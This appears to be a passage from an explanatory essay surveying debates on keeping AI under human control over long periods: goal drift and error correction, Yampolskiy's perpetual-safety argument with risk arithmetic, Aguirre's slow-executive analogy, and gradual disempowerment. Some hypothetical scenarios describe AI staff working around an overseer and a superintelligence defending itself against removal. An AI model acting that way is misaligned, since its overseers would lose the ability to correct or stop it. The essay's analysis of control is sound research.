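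This is possible partly because computers can store information in several copies and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and a computer repairs all the copies at the end of the year, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about one in 2 billion with 11. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hit the building would destroy all of them, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places.

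Landry and Ellen answer that correcting stored information doesn't correct what the AI does to the world. Suppose an accounts agent has a rule to treat suppliers fairly. Error correction can preserve the rule's exact wording for 1,000 years, but the agent may learn a very different idea of what is fair in that time. A perfectly preserved program can also poison a river if its programmers didn't know that the waste it releases is toxic.

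Finnveden and colleagues accept the first half of this. They write that error correction doesn't protect against changes that come from correctly processing new information, and that an AI has to learn in order to be any use. They suggest several remedies:

- The institution can restart an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever it has to make an important decision.
- It can tell several copies about the situation in different ways, and compare their answers.
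- It can reset working systems often, and have systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- If some new idea keeps causing disagreement, it can stop its systems from thinking about that idea.

At the extreme, the institution could halt all progress in technology and philosophy. That would make its goals much easier to preserve, but few people would want to live under such an institution.

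These remedies address the worry about software well, because a system that goes back to its tested state every month can't accumulate 500 years of small changes. They are weaker against changes in the environment, which can't be reset. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They also assume that the institution has no serious rivals. If it did, an institution that refused to change might lose to one that changed freely.

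An institution can also have stable goals without being under human control. Chin and colleagues define control as requiring that people can change their goals, so an institution that pursued a dead dictator's wishes for a million years would be extremely stable but completely out of our control. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people approve of, such as changes decided by a vote.

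### Is lasting safety like perpetual motion?

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy describes controlling a superintelligence as the problem of creating "a perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He repeated the comparison in September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification, where he said he was trying to publish more proofs.

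The comparison with a perpetual motion machine is misleading in two ways. A machine that produces more energy than it uses would break a law of physics in its first minute, but no known law rules out a superintelligence that stays safe for a minute or a century. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without outside help. An AI that people keep inspecting and repairing is more like a watermill, which can turn for centuries because a river keeps pushing it.

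*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break Yampolskiy's interview into premises. One is that keeping an AI safe permanently means writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This standard is stricter than necessary, because most bugs don't cause disasters. Banks run old software full of bugs, and people rarely lose their savings because of it. Another premise is that a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so a guarantee about the system may stop being true. This is a real problem for anyone who wants a proof of safety.

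*Designing for perpetual control* considers the case where only a tiny fraction of the ways a learning machine can change are safe. If the changes were random, the machine would soon become dangerous. Similarly, most ways of rearranging an aircraft's parts would make it crash, but mechanics replace parts for decades without making the aircraft less safe because they don't choose their changes at random.

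A better version of Yampolskiy's point uses only arithmetic. If an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. With any constant risk, however small, a catastrophe becomes almost certain given enough time.

The result is very different if the risk falls:

| Risk of catastrophe | No catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
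|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1% a year at first, halving every ten years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% in the first year, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Permanent safety is possible only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years. In the last row they add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 per cent, so the chance of permanent safety is about 98 per cent. In the second row the risk also keeps falling, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.

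Still, an AI that is certain to fail eventually may take a very long time to do so. In the second row, the chance of a catastrophe doesn't reach 50 per cent for about 10^30 years, while the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Most people would be very happy with this AI. We would therefore learn very little about the next 500 years from a proof that nobody can keep AI safe for ever.

In their summary of Yampolskiy's paper, Karl von Wendt and Ellen write that people can't "permanently" control a more intelligent agent. That may be true, but the arithmetic shows that the claim depends heavily on the word "permanently". The practical question is whether the risk can keep falling, and how fast.

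The risk of losing control of an AI system would fall as developers learn from mistakes, tools improve and regulators close loopholes. But it would rise if a new generation of AI could do things nobody had prepared for, as each new generation may. The overall risk also grows with the number of systems. If 1,000 companies each run an AI with an independent 0.1 per cent risk of failing within a year, the chance that at least one fails in that year is 63 per cent.

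Whether that is a disaster depends on what happens after the first failure. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of one of Landry's essays, imagines a barrier between the machines' part of the world and ours, and argues that "one pinhole is enough" for the machines to consume everything. But invaders can sometimes be removed after they get through. Conservationists cleared the island of South Georgia of rats about two centuries after ships brought them there. A superintelligence would be much harder to remove because, unlike rats, it could plan its defence.

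Koçak and colleagues found the same disagreement when they compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks developers can manage the risks step by step. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that humanity would have no second chance after extinction.

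### A company that runs 50 times faster

People could also lose control of AI in a few years, without centuries of selection. In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her staff. When she spends what feels to her like a week on a decision, almost a year passes for them. By the time she answers a question, they have had to handle the problem themselves, and the reports on her desk are out of date. Aguirre thinks people would be in her position if they tried to control a superintelligence.

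He says that for meaningful human control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow chief executive has the legal right to do all of these, but she acts too late to do most of them well. Her staff may also have goals of their own, in which case they have plenty of time to work around her.

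Speed alone doesn't remove control, however. Shareholders may look at a company only once a year, but they can still replace its management. A payment limit enforced outside an accounts agent works equally well whether the agent makes ten payments a day or a million. The chief executive could also order the company to stop and wait for her before doing anything irreversible. But a rival that never waited would get much more done, and competition of this kind is one of Aguirre's main reasons for pessimism. The order also works only if the staff can't get around it.

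Aguirre separates control from alignment, two things people often confuse. A company's staff might want the best for their slow chief executive and make her very rich, but she still wouldn't be running the company. Some people would be happy with that arrangement, but she couldn't correct the staff if they were wrong about what is best for her.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever disobeys anyone. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, but also because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a harsh ruler has to keep enough of them cooperating.

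If AI does people's work more cheaply, governments and companies no longer need people to do it. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. A company that sells mainly to other companies' AI agents has less reason to care what people want. These changes can also reinforce one another, even though each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. Companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence laws, and those laws can make it even easier to do without workers.

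This could happen on a small scale in an accounts department. The company replaces one clerk with an AI agent, the agent does well, and the company replaces the next clerk. After ten years, nobody at the company knows how to check the books. The agents haven't broken any rules, and the company can still switch them off, but if it did, it couldn't pay its staff the next day.

The argument has gaps. Many people already receive money without working, including children and pensioners, because voters and laws protect them. States that live on oil money offer some evidence about governments that depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Several are dictatorships, which fits the argument, but Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so the state of a country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

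Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that none of the usual tools for controlling a model would detect. An interpretability tool that searched every agent in the economy for bad intentions might find none, because the danger lies in how institutions have changed.

### Control that comes from institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also look for control outside the model, but they are much more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. This would give people time to find problems and adapt.

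They think it is a mistake to expect a model to be safe by itself. When someone asks a model to write a friendly email from a bank, the model often can't tell whether the person works for the bank or wants to steal from its customers, because the text may be the same in both cases. The email provider can see that the same sender has written to 50,000 strangers, and the bank can notice a strange transfer, so both are much better placed to stop the fraud.

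Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore spend more effort on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. Most of the tools, such as limited permissions, automatic cut-outs and auditable records, are familiar. Leveson's work on aircraft and spacecraft belongs to the same tradition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will become a large part of many people's jobs.

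*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that restricting an AI's access to tools, infrastructure and dangerous knowledge would still help against a very intelligent system, because such a system has to act through them. But it accepts that in purely digital work an AI can try things quickly and in parallel, without waiting for a laboratory or a factory. Resilience is much harder to provide there, since people may have minutes rather than years to respond.

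Under this approach, the simple answer to Landry's argument is that nobody has to build fully autonomous AI. An economy of machines that mines its own metals and builds its own factories would take a huge amount of construction, which governments could see coming and refuse to permit. Landry and his colleagues would welcome such a refusal, since they don't want anyone ever to build fully autonomous AI. But they doubt that people will hold back, because a little more automation will be profitable at each stage.

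Kulveit and colleagues raise a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If courts, regulators and companies are to supply the control that models lack, these institutions must keep working for people, and AI may weaken their reasons for doing so. Institutions have time to adapt if AI spreads slowly, but people could also forget how to manage without AI during that time.

Institutions can at least test whether they can still work without an AI agent. A company could have its staff close the books without the agent for one month a year. This would be slow and add costs, and the staff would probably make mistakes. But if they couldn't close the books at all, the company would know that it had become too dependent on the agent to switch it off.
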